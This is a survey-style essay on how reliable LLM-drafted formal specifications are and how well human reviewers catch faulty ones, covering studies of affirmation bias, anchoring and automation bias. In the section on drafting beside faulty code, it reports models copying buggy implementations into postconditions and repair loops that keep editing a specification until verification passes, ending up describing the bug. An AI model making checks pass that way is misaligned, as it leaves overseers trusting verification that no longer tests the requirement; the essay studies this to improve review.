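The review found nine errors that the automatic checks had missed. In each case, the draft had passed the tests and the judges, and a proof had shown that the two versions of the postcondition agreed, but both versions contained the same misunderstanding. In two problems, a judge correctly rejected a draft, but the repair introduced the error that the reviewer later found. In another, a judge identified a defect but accepted it on a second reading.

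The second review covered new drafts instead of reference problems. Two of the authors read 100 specifications that had passed the automatic evaluation, half from the 27-billion-parameter model in the table and half from a smaller one. Each read 60, and they agreed on all 20 that both had read. They confirmed 90 of the 100 as correct. With a sample of this size, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 17%.

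All ten errors the reviewers found were in the precondition, where the draft left out a limit on the inputs that the problem had stated. The missing limit was a guarantee that the answer fits in a 32-bit integer in three cases, a range of values or an alphabet in three, a guarantee about the input's structure in three, and a time format in one.

These ten errors are among the less dangerous. When a precondition omits a limit, the specification requires correct answers even on inputs the client will never supply. Code that meets such a specification still does everything the client wanted, but a correct program can fail its proof because of the extra inputs, and someone then has to investigate. The opposite error, a precondition that excludes inputs the client cares about, would let a wrong program pass undetected, but it did not appear in this sample.

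For short problems with clear descriptions and test cases, roughly 5% to 10% of the drafts that pass good automatic checks are still wrong. I expect the rate to be higher for requirements from ordinary work, because a client's email seldom includes the input limits and worked examples that LeetCode problems provide.

### Drafting beside faulty code

Teams often ask a model for a specification when they already have some code. The model can then describe what the code does instead of what it is required to do, which is harmless if the code is right. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested what happens when the code may be wrong.

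The study used 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 programming-contest problems. Of the programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, wrote specifications in ACSL, a notation for annotating C programs, and the verifier Frama-C tried to prove that each program met its specification. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off, which probably lowered every score.

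Frama-C verified 36.6% of the correct programs when GPT-5.5 worked from the code alone, 25.2% when the model had both the code and the requirement, and 10.4% when it had the requirement and only the first line of the function.

One of their examples shows why. The problem defines a diamond of cells that starts as a single cell and, at each step, gains every cell that touches one of its sides. The program returns `2*n*(n-1)+1`. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied that formula into the postcondition, and the proof succeeded immediately because it compared the formula with itself. Given the requirement as well, the model defined the diamond step by step, as the problem does. That specification may well be more faithful, but Frama-C couldn't prove that the stepwise definition leads to the formula. A tool that picks whichever draft verifies would pick the copy. If the program had returned `2*n*(n-1)`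 by mistake, a copied postcondition would have verified just as easily.

For the 903 incorrect programs, the models were given the requirement and the faulty code without being told that the code was faulty. A faithful specification should make the proof fail, but proofs fail for many reasons, so Wang, Chen and colleagues also ran each draft on up to 40 test cases to see which outputs it accepted. They sorted the drafts that passed a syntax and type check as follows.

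| Model | Drafts that passed the check | Faithful | Wrong | Misled by the code | Too weak | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 235 | 156 | 27 | 6 | 303 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 222 | 103 | 48 | 35 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 219 | 109 | 36 | 33 | 116 |

Each model wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the faulty programs. GPT-5.5 wrote many more drafts that passed the check than the other models did, but barely any more that were faithful.

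The drafts marked "misled" or "too weak" are those for which Frama-C verified the faulty program, the outcome verification is meant to prevent. GPT-5.5 produced 33 of them, or 4.5% of its drafts that passed the check, and GPT-5.4-mini produced 83, or 17%. Most of these drafts followed the faulty code ("misled") rather than saying too little ("too weak").

I think these figures understate the problem. A draft counts as "wrong" if the proof failed but the draft accepted at least 60% of the program's wrong outputs when run. These drafts also tolerate the faulty behaviour, and the proof may have failed only because of another annotation, such as a condition on a loop. A better prover or one more round of repair could have made the proof pass. Adding these drafts to the misled and weak ones brings the share that accepts the faulty behaviour to about 45% of the drafts that could be classified,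 for all three models, while the other 55% follow the requirement.

Those percentages have several limitations. The study could not classify 42% of GPT-5.5's drafts, many of which used definitions too complex for the test tool. People who sorted 150 drafts by hand agreed only moderately with the automatic labels. The study labelled drafts "faithful" without checking whether they also rejected correct outputs, so some of those drafts may be too strict. It also didn't request specifications for the same faulty programs with the code hidden, so it can't show how many drafts were bad because the model saw the code.

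RULER, a workflow built by the same team, partly addresses this problem. The model first writes the precondition and postcondition from the requirement alone, then receives the code and writes the full specification. This raised the number of faithful drafts from GPT-5.5 from 235 to 256, but the other two models did slightly worse. A second version also includes up to three rounds of repair, in which the model receives the verifier's messages and a judge decides when to stop. The judge may accept a draft whose proof fails, because a failed proof can be the right result when the code is faulty.

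Across the three models, repair raised the share of faithful specifications on faulty code from 25% with a plain prompt to 29%. But for GPT-5.5, the number of faithful drafts fell slightly, from 256 to 251, and its best results came after the first round. A failed proof doesn't show whether the specification or the program is wrong, so a model that keeps editing the specification until verification succeeds can end up with one that describes the bug.

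Much of the difficulty probably lies in stating the requirement formally, in a way a verifier can handle, and less in interpreting it. In a comparison on 557 of the programs, GPT-5.5 used HoarePrompt, a method that reasons through the code step by step in plain English and then judges whether it meets the requirement. It accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and only 6.4% of the incorrect ones. With formal drafts from a plain prompt, the same model and Frama-C could confirm only about a quarter of the correct programs.

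### Which errors are hard to see on the page

No study has counted all the errors in model-drafted specifications under one scheme, but the same few kinds recur. A reader can do much more about some than about others.

A clause that directly contradicts the requirement is the easiest error to see, at least for a reader who knows what the client meant. A missing clause is much harder to notice. In one HumanEval task, the program must sort the elements at every third position of a list and leave the rest in place. The experts' specification has three clauses: the output is a reordering of the input, the other positions keep their values, and the values at every third position are in order. Without the reordering clause, a program could fill every third position with zeros and still satisfy the specification, yet the two remaining clauses would look like a sensible description of the task. Missing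 tie-breaking rules and missing input limits are errors of the same kind, though a reader can find a missing limit by checking the limits in the requirement one by one.

A specification that uses a one-way implication where it needs an equivalence is missing a clause. Another LeetCode problem asks whether a list contains a run of at least two neighbouring numbers whose sum is a multiple of *k*. The right postcondition is that the result is true if and only if such a run exists (`↔` in Lean). If a draft has `→` instead, it requires only that a run exists whenever the result is true, so a program that always answers "false" satisfies it. The two versions differ by one symbol, and many people would read them the same way in English. Similarly, in optimisation problems, a draft can require that the result is achievable without requiring that nothing better is. Wang, Yuan and colleagues ask a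 model to invent wrong outputs that target this flaw.

Careful readers can also miss errors in boundary cases. A HumanEval task asks for the first of the longest strings in a list. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a clause requiring every occurrence of the result to come no later than any string of the same length. In the list `["a", "a"]`, the result occurs at positions 0 and 1, so the clause requires 1 to be no greater than 0, which no output can satisfy. The clause should have referred only to the result's earliest position. Trying a list with a repeated string quickly reveals the fault, but someone who only reads the clause may never notice it, because it sounds like a definition of "first". Since the fault makes the specification too strict, a failed proof would at least draw attention to it.

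Some errors are invisible to readers who don't know the specification language's grammar. One reference problem in AuXSpec contained a clause of the form `∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B`, which Lean groups as `(i < n → A) ↔ B`. For positions at or beyond *n*, the part in brackets is automatically true, so the clause requires B to hold there, and the specification rejects every output. A reader will take the clause to mean that, for every position below *n*, A holds exactly when B does. The human reviewer approved the specification, and an attempted proof exposed the error.

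Copied implementation detail looks the most convincing. The formula for the diamond is short, it matches the code exactly, and the proof succeeds. But a copied formula would match the code even if the code were wrong, so a reviewer has to set the code aside and derive the formula from the requirement, or at least work out the first few values by hand (1 cell, then 5, then 13).

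## How often people notice that a specification is wrong

Approval depends on the detection rate, the share of wrong specifications that a reviewer notices. Measuring it means showing people specifications with known faults and counting how many they catch. Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment of this kind with Dafny, Lean or Verus. The existing experiments use temporal logic, the specification language Z and, most recently, postconditions in Python. In the two that compare valid and faulty specifications most directly, people were much better at recognising the valid ones.

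### Rules for a game of capture the flag

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can tell if a set of rules guarantees the right outcome. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, such as "within ten steps the robot reaches the door". Each specification limited what the blue team could do in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Participants looked at a starting position and a specification and chose one of three answers:

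- the specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins;
- it is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- it is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

The 62 participants came from a pool of volunteers at MIT and from formal-methods research groups. Thirteen counted as familiar with formal methods, after the researchers lowered some self-ratings because a few people had mistaken everyday arithmetic for formal logic. Everyone did practice questions with feedback and then judged 30 specifications drawn at random from a set of 60. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols, and participants saw them as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

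On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%, better than the average participant.

Siu and colleagues found affirmation bias, a tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is. On valid specifications, participants gave more right answers than wrong ones (d = 0.82, where d is the gap in standard deviations and 0.8 counts as large by convention). On specifications that allowed blue to lose, they gave more wrong answers than right ones (d = −1.12). Some of those wrong answers may have been "no plan can satisfy it", in which case the participant noticed a problem but named the wrong one.

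They suspect that participants took a shortcut. A made-up item, simpler than the real ones, shows how this would work. Blue starts on the home square and moves one square at a time. It wins by reaching the flag and returning home, and it loses if it enters the square of a red agent, which never moves.

```
top row:      home     red      flag
bottom row:   empty    empty    empty
```

The specification requires blue to be on the flag square within ten moves, and on the home square within ten moves after that. In temporal logic, with `F` for "at some point", it looks like this:

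```
F[0,10]( flag and F[0,10] home )
```

A participant looks for a plan that satisfies the specification and finds that blue can go down, right, right and up to the flag, then back the same way. This plan takes eight moves and wins, so the participant answers "valid". But blue could also go straight along the top row, through the red agent. That plan loses, yet it satisfies the specification too, because the specification never mentions the red agent. The correct answer is therefore "invalid". Adding a clause that keeps blue off the red square at every step would fix the specification.

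A participant who takes this shortcut checks that some permitted plan wins, when the task was to check that every one does. Someone using the same shortcut would miss a weak postcondition, such as the one for removing duplicates that also accepts the empty list. A reviewer who tries only the right output, `[1, 3, 4]`, will not see the fault. Siu and colleagues inferred the shortcut from the pattern of answers and did not record how participants reasoned, so it remains a plausible guess.

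The experiment differs from an approval step in ways that could raise or lower the detection rate. The game was new to everyone, and 49 of the 62 participants had little or no background in formal methods, which probably lowered their scores. Little was at stake beyond a few dollars. Nobody told participants that a model had written the specifications. A rule about a robot's movements over time also differs from a postcondition on a program's output. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures to real validation work.

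### Postconditions that a model wrote

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and two co-authors, 2026) reports an experiment much closer to an approval step. All 86 participants could read Python, and two-thirds were professional developers. The specifications were postconditions written by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for 26 HumanEval functions in the earlier work by Endres and colleagues. For each function, the team selected one correct postcondition and one that raises an error on at least one correct result. Each participant judged ten postconditions, could see each function's description and code, and could assume that the code was right.

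Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions as correct but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not their answer was right.

The widest gap came from a function that returns the sorted, unique elements two lists have in common. The incorrect postcondition was:

```
ret == sorted([value for value in l1 if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
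```

The postcondition is wrong because the count of one applies to the result, while the values come from the first list with their repeats. For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the correct result is `[1]`, but the right-hand side produces `[1, 1]`. The postcondition still mentions sorting, membership in both lists and a count of one, so it seems to include every idea in the description. Only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. The bias did not affect every function this way. For a function about matching parentheses, 82% spotted the incorrect postcondition, but only 18% accepted the correct one.

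Suppose a model produces 1,000 drafts and 100 are wrong, a share at the upper end of the estimates for drafts that pass good automatic checks. At these rates, a reviewer would reject about 49 of the wrong drafts and 235 of the 900 correct ones. Of the 716 accepted drafts, 51 would be wrong, so review would lower the error rate from 10% to about 7%, but about five in six of the rejected drafts would be correct. If human authors get 10% of specifications wrong, human approval with a detection rate of 49% can match them only when the model gets fewer than about 20% of its drafts wrong, even if the reviewer never makes a correct draft wrong.

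Every incorrect postcondition in this experiment was too strict, a fault that a failed proof often exposes anyway. The experiment examined the more dangerous fault, a postcondition that is too weak, only indirectly, by asking participants how completely each postcondition captured the function's behaviour. For correct postconditions, the team compared these ratings with the share of deliberately broken programs that each one catches. The two tended to rise together, which Kaufman and Murali interpret as an intuitive sense of completeness. However, the rank correlation was only 0.18, so a reviewer's impression that a postcondition is thorough is weak evidence that it is. In the capture-the-flag study, the specifications that allowed a loss were too weak, and participants mostly misjudged them.

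Participants who correctly rejected an incorrect postcondition spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it. For correct postconditions, participants spent about the same time whether they answered correctly or not. This fits an older psychology result, which Siu and colleagues cite, that people take longer to process negative information than positive information.

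To find out how people reach their judgements, Kaufman and Murali asked ten more participants to think aloud while judging five postconditions each. Participants commonly compared the postcondition with the description clause by clause. This works well for finding missing clauses, and one participant noticed at once that a postcondition didn't require all the numbers to be integers. The method works badly when every clause has a counterpart but the clauses combine incorrectly, as in the postcondition for common elements. Participants also tried inputs that might break the postcondition. They used such a counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases in which they judged a postcondition incorrect, but in 14 of those 18 they were confirming an existing suspicion. Far fewer looked for a counterexample to a postcondition that seemed right.

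The ten participants answered 39 of 50 questions correctly, or 78%, compared with about 56% expected from the online results for the same five functions. Having to explain a judgement to somebody else may improve it, but ten people are too few to be sure, and these participants always had an accurate comment beside the postcondition.

Kaufman and Murali suggest that the detection rate may have been low because developers are inclined to accept whatever an AI produces, or because it is harder to establish that a logical statement is wrong than that it is right. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it had no comparison group that believed a person had written the postconditions. But affirmation bias also appeared in the capture-the-flag study, where nobody attributed the specifications to a model, so trust in AI cannot be the whole explanation.

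In both experiments, about half of the specifications were wrong. If only 5% to 10% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer may read a dozen correct ones before reaching a wrong one. Neither experiment tested how well people stay alert when errors are that rare.

### Misreading a formula and miswriting one

Reviewers can also accept a wrong specification because they misunderstand the notation. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how people understand linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of states without exact times. Two of its authors had attended a research talk whose introduction to this logic contained a mistake. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew the logic, noticed it.

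The team asked people to translate short formulas into English and short English statements into formulas. Two groups were students from a university course in applied logic, and the third was researchers who had used the logic before. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Group | Wrong when translating logic into English | Wrong when translating English into logic |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
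| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Each group made about twice as many errors when writing formulas as when reading them. This is the best evidence that approving a specification is easier than writing one, but the comparison probably overstates the difference. Participants could correctly translate `Red until Green` as "Red is on until Green is on" without knowing exactly what `until` requires. Some written formulas were counted as wrong because participants had understood the English differently from the researchers, and the students wrote theirs without the tool they normally used to check them. Also, participants translating a formula only had to say what it means, while an approver must also notice when that meaning differs from the requirement.

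Readers and writers both made one mistake that could lead people to approve a wrong specification. In this logic, a formula describes only the first state unless a temporal operator extends it to later ones. So `Red => after(after(after(Red)))` means that if the red light is on at the start, it is on again three steps later. Some readers took it to mean that this happens *whenever* the red light is on, which would require an `always` around the formula. Leaving out an `always` was also the most common mistake when people wrote formulas. If a draft omits a necessary `always` and the reader interprets the formula as if it were there, the reader approves a specification that is too weak.

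Another formula required the red light, whenever it is on, to go off in the next state and come on again in the state after that. Several participants wrote that the light blinks forever, missing that the formula also allows the light never to come on. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias, in which people picture one case that fits the formula and don't look for others. This resembles the shortcut that Siu and colleagues suspect.

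Greenman's team also gave participants a formula and a specific sequence of states and asked whether the sequence satisfied the formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers to look for affirmation bias. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every comparison except one group's answers about sequences that did not satisfy the formula. This exception is consistent with Siu and colleagues' own results but is weak support for them, since it could come from a small sample. Accuracy was higher overall than in the capture-the-flag study, probably because the participants had training, chose between two answers instead of three, and had to consider only one sequence at a time.

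Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1996), in *Seven lesser known myths of formal methods*, set out to test whether the systematic errors people make with logical statements in ordinary language also occur in formal notation. The experiments in Vinter (1998), *Evaluating formal specifications*, indicate that they do in Z, an older specification language based on set theory. How people reasoned about a formula depended on its subject matter, whether its terms were positive or negative, and the reader's experience. According to Siu and colleagues' summary of this work, even computer scientists trained in Z fell back on everyday habits of reasoning, especially when a specification referred to things in the real world. One such habit was matching bias, treating a case as relevant because it shares words with the rule. In a review, this bias could make a clause look right because it repeats the requirement's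 vocabulary, as the faulty postcondition for common elements did.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer reported better results in 2014 from students taking a course on specification and verification. According to Siu and colleagues, the students were right 89% of the time on Z's symbols, 79% on logical implications and 63% on incomplete operations. Recognising symbols mostly takes memory. The students did worst on incomplete operations, which come closest to what an approver has to find, since many faults in specifications are omissions.

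### Whether presentation or expertise helps

Putting a specification into more familiar words did not raise reviewers' accuracy in either of the two main experiments. In the capture-the-flag study, participants preferred English text to formulas and decision trees, but the format made no significant difference to how often they were right. The length and nesting of the specification made no significant difference either, though Siu told MIT News (2023) that none of the specifications was longer than a paragraph of text. Harder specifications could still show an effect.

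Kaufman and Murali tested comments that explained each postcondition in English. Accurate comments brought no significant improvement over no comment. Participants were right 54% of the time when the comment left out part of what the postcondition required, compared with 63% without a comment. That difference was not statistically significant, but the drop relative to accurate comments was. Incomplete comments also made participants more confident than no comment did. A model that drafts a specification can easily write an explanation to go with it, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first may judge that instead of the formula.

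These results are consistent with Shevrin and Maoz's finding that simpler formulas are easier to understand, because a reader can understand every clause of a specification and still not ask what it fails to rule out.

Claims that specifications are easy for people to interpret have usually gone untested. Siu and colleagues searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic specifications, none of which had tested it on anyone besides the authors. Some newer work asks people only for their opinion. *SpecSyn* (2026), for example, reports that 17 graduate students found its generated specifications accurate and helpful. In both of the main experiments, people felt about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so favourable ratings are poor evidence that reviewers would notice a fault.

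Expertise helps somewhat. In the capture-the-flag study, people more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was modest (0.28). The 13 familiar participants were highly confident both when they were right and when they were wrong, while unfamiliar participants were very slightly less confident when they were wrong. According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter's work on Z found that years of experience predicted accuracy better than the kind of training did, and that a short course helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. Among Greenman's participants, researchers made fewer mistakes than students. But among the Python programmers, neither general experience nor practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. Siu and colleagues suggest that expertise may have a limited effect because formal-methods training teaches people to construct rules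 but gives little practice in breaking them. They think training in auditing or quality assurance might help more.

Two benchmark audits show how well experts do when they review real specifications carefully. Neither was a controlled experiment, because nobody knew in advance where all the faults were. *VeriContest* (2026) is a collection of 1,006 programming problems for Verus. An automatic tool tested most of the postconditions, and two experts read the 152 that it could not handle. They initially agreed on 131, or 86%. After discussing the other 21, they judged 10 of them too weak. The review found 13 weak postconditions in total, so in most of the faulty cases one of the two experts had at first seen nothing wrong. Assuming that both had flagged the other three, each expert caught 8 of the 13 on average, or 62%. The rate would be lower if both experts missed any faults. Experts can therefore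 agree on 86% of specifications and still detect faults quite poorly, because most of the agreement is about specifications that are fine.

The AuXSpec audit by Wang and colleagues gives a similar figure for Lean. The reviewer answered a specific question about each part of a specification and recorded an error only with a test case that exposed it. Proof attempts exposed five specification errors independently of the reviewer, so those errors are the fairest test of the review. The reviewer found three of them, or 60%.

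With so few errors, the true rate in either audit could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower. Detection may also get worse as specifications get harder. The AuXSpec audit lists faulty postconditions in 4 of the 72 easy problems but only 1 of the 73 hard ones. The models seem unlikely to have made fewer mistakes on the hard problems. When the team tried to prove that the two versions of each postcondition agreed across all 3,037 problems, it found errors in 1.6% of the hard problems and 1.0% of the easy ones. The reviewer may have missed more of the faults in the hard problems, although with counts this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

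## Anchoring and automation bias in reviewers of drafts

Reviewers in Kaufman and Murali's Python experiment recognised only about half of the wrong postconditions. Affirmation bias may explain part of that, regardless of who wrote the postconditions. An approval step can lead reviewers to miss more errors through anchoring, because they see an answer before working one out, and through automation bias, because they know a machine produced it.

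Anchoring is the tendency of a first suggestion to shift later judgements toward it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant starting point has this effect. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) lists two forms: people overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or they adopt a wrong answer the system gave. Some researchers count anchoring on a machine's advice as part of automation bias, but it helps to distinguish the two in an approval step because they affect different parts of the review.

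### Both biases on one draft

Take the request to remove duplicates again, from a client who means drop-all and, to keep the example short, doesn't care about order. A model returns this draft:

```
# the result holds the distinct numbers of the input
len(result) == len(set(result))
all(x in numbers for x in result)
```

The `len` line forbids repeats in the output, and the `all` line requires every output number to come from the input. No clause requires any input number to appear in the output, so the draft accepts the empty list.

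A reviewer with automation bias trusts the tool because it has been right for weeks. The reviewer sees that the two clauses fit the comment and that the comment roughly fits the request, and approves the draft. If a new colleague had written the same lines, the reviewer might have tested them with an empty list.

An anchored reviewer may be perfectly suspicious of the tool. This reviewer tries the empty list, sees the gap and adds a clause:

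```
all(x in result for x in numbers)
```

The new clause completes the draft on the draft's own reading. Every input number must now appear, so for `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` the specification accepts `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and rejects `[1, 3, 4]`, which is what the client wanted. Before the repair, the specification was too weak but did at least accept the right output. The client needed this clause instead:

```
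all((x in result) == (numbers.count(x) == 1) for x in numbers)
```

The specification requires a number to appear in the output exactly when it occurs once in the input. To write this, the reviewer has to reread the request and give up the comment's interpretation of it.

How well approval works depends on the chance that a reviewer both finds a fault and repairs it correctly. Automation bias mainly lowers the chance of finding it, and anchoring mainly lowers the chance of repairing it correctly. Anchoring can also hide a fault entirely if the draft states the wrong reading without any gap. The two chances multiply, so a reviewer who finds 80% of faults and correctly repairs three-quarters of those fixes 60%. That is less than the 67% needed to match human authorship in the earlier example, where models got 30% of drafts wrong and authors 10%.

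Different changes to the review should also reduce each bias. If reviewers miss faults because of automation bias, they should find more when they believe a junior engineer wrote the draft. That belief should make little difference to anchored reviewers, who should do better if they write down their own interpretation of the request before opening the draft.

### Checking emissions figures

The largest of the experiments on how people check AI suggestions used a task with clear right answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people in the United States through an online work platform. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as the company's indirect emissions for 2020, and the participant marked it as correct or incorrect. The researchers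 had written the suggestions themselves to control where the errors were, and they modelled the errors on ones that language models had made in similar work.

They varied three things independently, which gave eight groups, and assigned people to the groups at random:

- some participants had to type the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect, while others only had to mark it;
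- the first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong;
- half of the participants could win a bonus of 75 pence, on top of a payment of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate tenth.

Only the last seven tables counted toward the results. Four of those had wrong suggestions and three had right ones.

Participants who had to type a correction marked fewer suggestions as incorrect. They missed more errors, which is the result Beck and colleagues stress, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% (p = 0.028), but the difference disappeared when the analysis controlled for who the participants were and how long they spent. Beck and colleagues chart the changes in missed errors and false alarms without giving their sizes, and they describe the tendency to avoid work as weak. The extra effort seems to have made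 people more reluctant to reject suggestions, whether correct or not.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured, including age, sex and ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. This result is the most relevant to automation bias, because everyone checked the same kind of material but held different opinions of its source. However, attitudes can't be assigned at random, so some other trait associated with scepticism could be responsible.

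The experiment also favoured sceptics, since more than half of the suggestions that counted were wrong. Suppose that a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 30% of correct items, while a more trusting reviewer catches 60% and wrongly flags 25%. If four in seven items are wrong, the sceptic judges 70% of items correctly and the trusting reviewer 66%. If only one in ten is wrong, which is closer to the rate for good model drafts, the trusting reviewer does better, with 73.5% against 70%. A team might still prefer the sceptic, who at that rate would miss 10 fewer wrong specifications in 1,000 drafts but send 45 more correct ones for a second look. That is worthwhile as long as nobody damages a correct draft while rechecking it.

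The accuracy of the first three suggestions did not meaningfully affect how people handled the rest, which counts against the simple explanation that early successes make reviewers complacent. But the paper describes no feedback between tables, so participants could learn that the early suggestions were bad only by catching the errors themselves. Beck and colleagues also acknowledge that ten tables may be too few for trust to build or tiredness to set in.

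The bonus had no consistent effect either. It may have been too small, or out of reach for most people, but the pattern of errors suggests that participants didn't understand some of the rules, which a bonus can't do much to fix. They caught 82% of misspelt figures, such as ones with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the definitions in the instructions. In one table, the suggestion was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% got it right.

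People spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds). The Python reviewers, by contrast, spent longer on the wrong postconditions they caught than on the wrong ones they accepted.

The experiment had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions, and none that thought the suggestions came from a person. It therefore shows what affects how people check output labelled as AI, but not whether the label or the suggestion itself caused any of the errors.

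### Pathologists' second estimates

Rosbach's team came closer to measuring the effect of advice, because they knew what each participant had thought without it. The study had 28 participants, all but three of them qualified pathologists and more than half with over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then judged the same images two weeks later with an estimate from a real AI system on the screen. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, participants had only ten seconds per image for ten of the images.

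To count cases of automation bias, the researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (7%), a participant who had been correct alone switched to the wrong side in agreement with a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, a participant corrected a wrong estimate after seeing correct AI advice. The advice therefore caused more errors at the threshold than it corrected, but it reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

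Rosbach and colleagues note that 7% is within the range of 6% to 11% that a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues reported for other medical tasks. The 7% figure is probably too low for planning an approval step, because the 560 assessments include all the cases in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. If only the half of the images with substantial errors could mislead, the rate on those was about 14%. Excluding the cases in which the participant was wrong from the start would raise it further.

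The figure could be too high because no group did the task twice without AI. Estimating cell percentages by eye is hard, so some estimates near 25% would have crossed the threshold on a second look two weeks later even without AI. This probably accounts for some of the 38 reversals and some of the 29 rescues.

To measure anchoring, the team modelled each final estimate as a weighted average:

```
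final estimate = (1 − w) × own first estimate + w × AI estimate
```

If a pathologist first estimated 20%, the AI estimated 40% and the pathologist's final answer was 28%, then *w* is 0.4, because the answer moved 40% of the way toward the AI's estimate. The statistical model, which let the two weights vary separately, gave 0.55 for the participants' own estimates and 0.44 for the AI's. Rosbach's team cites earlier research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way toward advice.

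A weight of 0.44 doesn't by itself show a bias, because it is sensible to average two independent estimates of similar quality, which gives each a weight of about one-half. Participants also moved toward the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own first one, though they moved less. This is better evidence of bias, but participants couldn't always tell which estimate was worse, so some of that movement may have been reasonable trust.

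Time pressure didn't change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, which happened in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. The resulting errors were larger under pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4, and Rosbach's team concludes that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. With only 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread in both, that difference could easily be chance. The evidence that pressure increased anchoring is firmer. The weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under pressure, and a related measure of reliance, based on each participant's average, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). Results from other studies of time pressure differ, and some found that people relied on automation less when they had to hurry.

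More experienced participants relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, or 0.18 from the lowest level to the highest, though only two participants had less than five years of experience. Relying less also means ignoring good advice, so it isn't always better. Participants who felt surer of an answer while the AI's estimate was on the screen relied on it more. The AI also raised participants' average confidence from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5.

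### Professionals who ignore the machine

Not every study finds automation bias in experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of AI help with data analysis and decisions. Many found that users trusted recommendations over their own judgement, but others found little or no sign of this. Results conflicted even among studies that gave domain experts a single recommendation to accept or reject, a task much like approving a drafted specification. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute the conflict to poor descriptions of the tasks and too little testing with the people who would actually do them. They add that overloaded users sometimes rely on the AI and sometimes stop using it, and that nobody yet knows why.

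The pathologists weren't especially compliant either, crossing the threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments, counting both good and bad advice.

In some hospitals, a model drafts replies to patients' messages and a clinician decides what to send. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City and found that overall use of the drafts was 19.4%. Better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts and reports that clinicians in real-world pilots adopted few drafts and edited nearly all the ones they adopted before sending them.

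So professionals don't accept every draft. But a low rate of use doesn't show that they catch most errors, because a clinician can discard four drafts for being too long and then send a fifth with a wrong instruction in it. Clinicians can also write the reply themselves in a minute or two. A client who can't write Dafny can't write the specification themselves, and even an engineer who can will find it slow, so reviewers of specifications have a stronger reason to keep the draft.

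Evidence from clinical notes is more encouraging. According to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded speech, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a far better result than the Python reviewers achieved. However, speech recognition often gets words wrong, and a reviewer can see a wrong word on the page. *For the record* warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the clinician has to notice that something is missing. A clinician who was in the room can at least remember what the patient said, while an engineer checking somebody else's requirement has no comparable memory.

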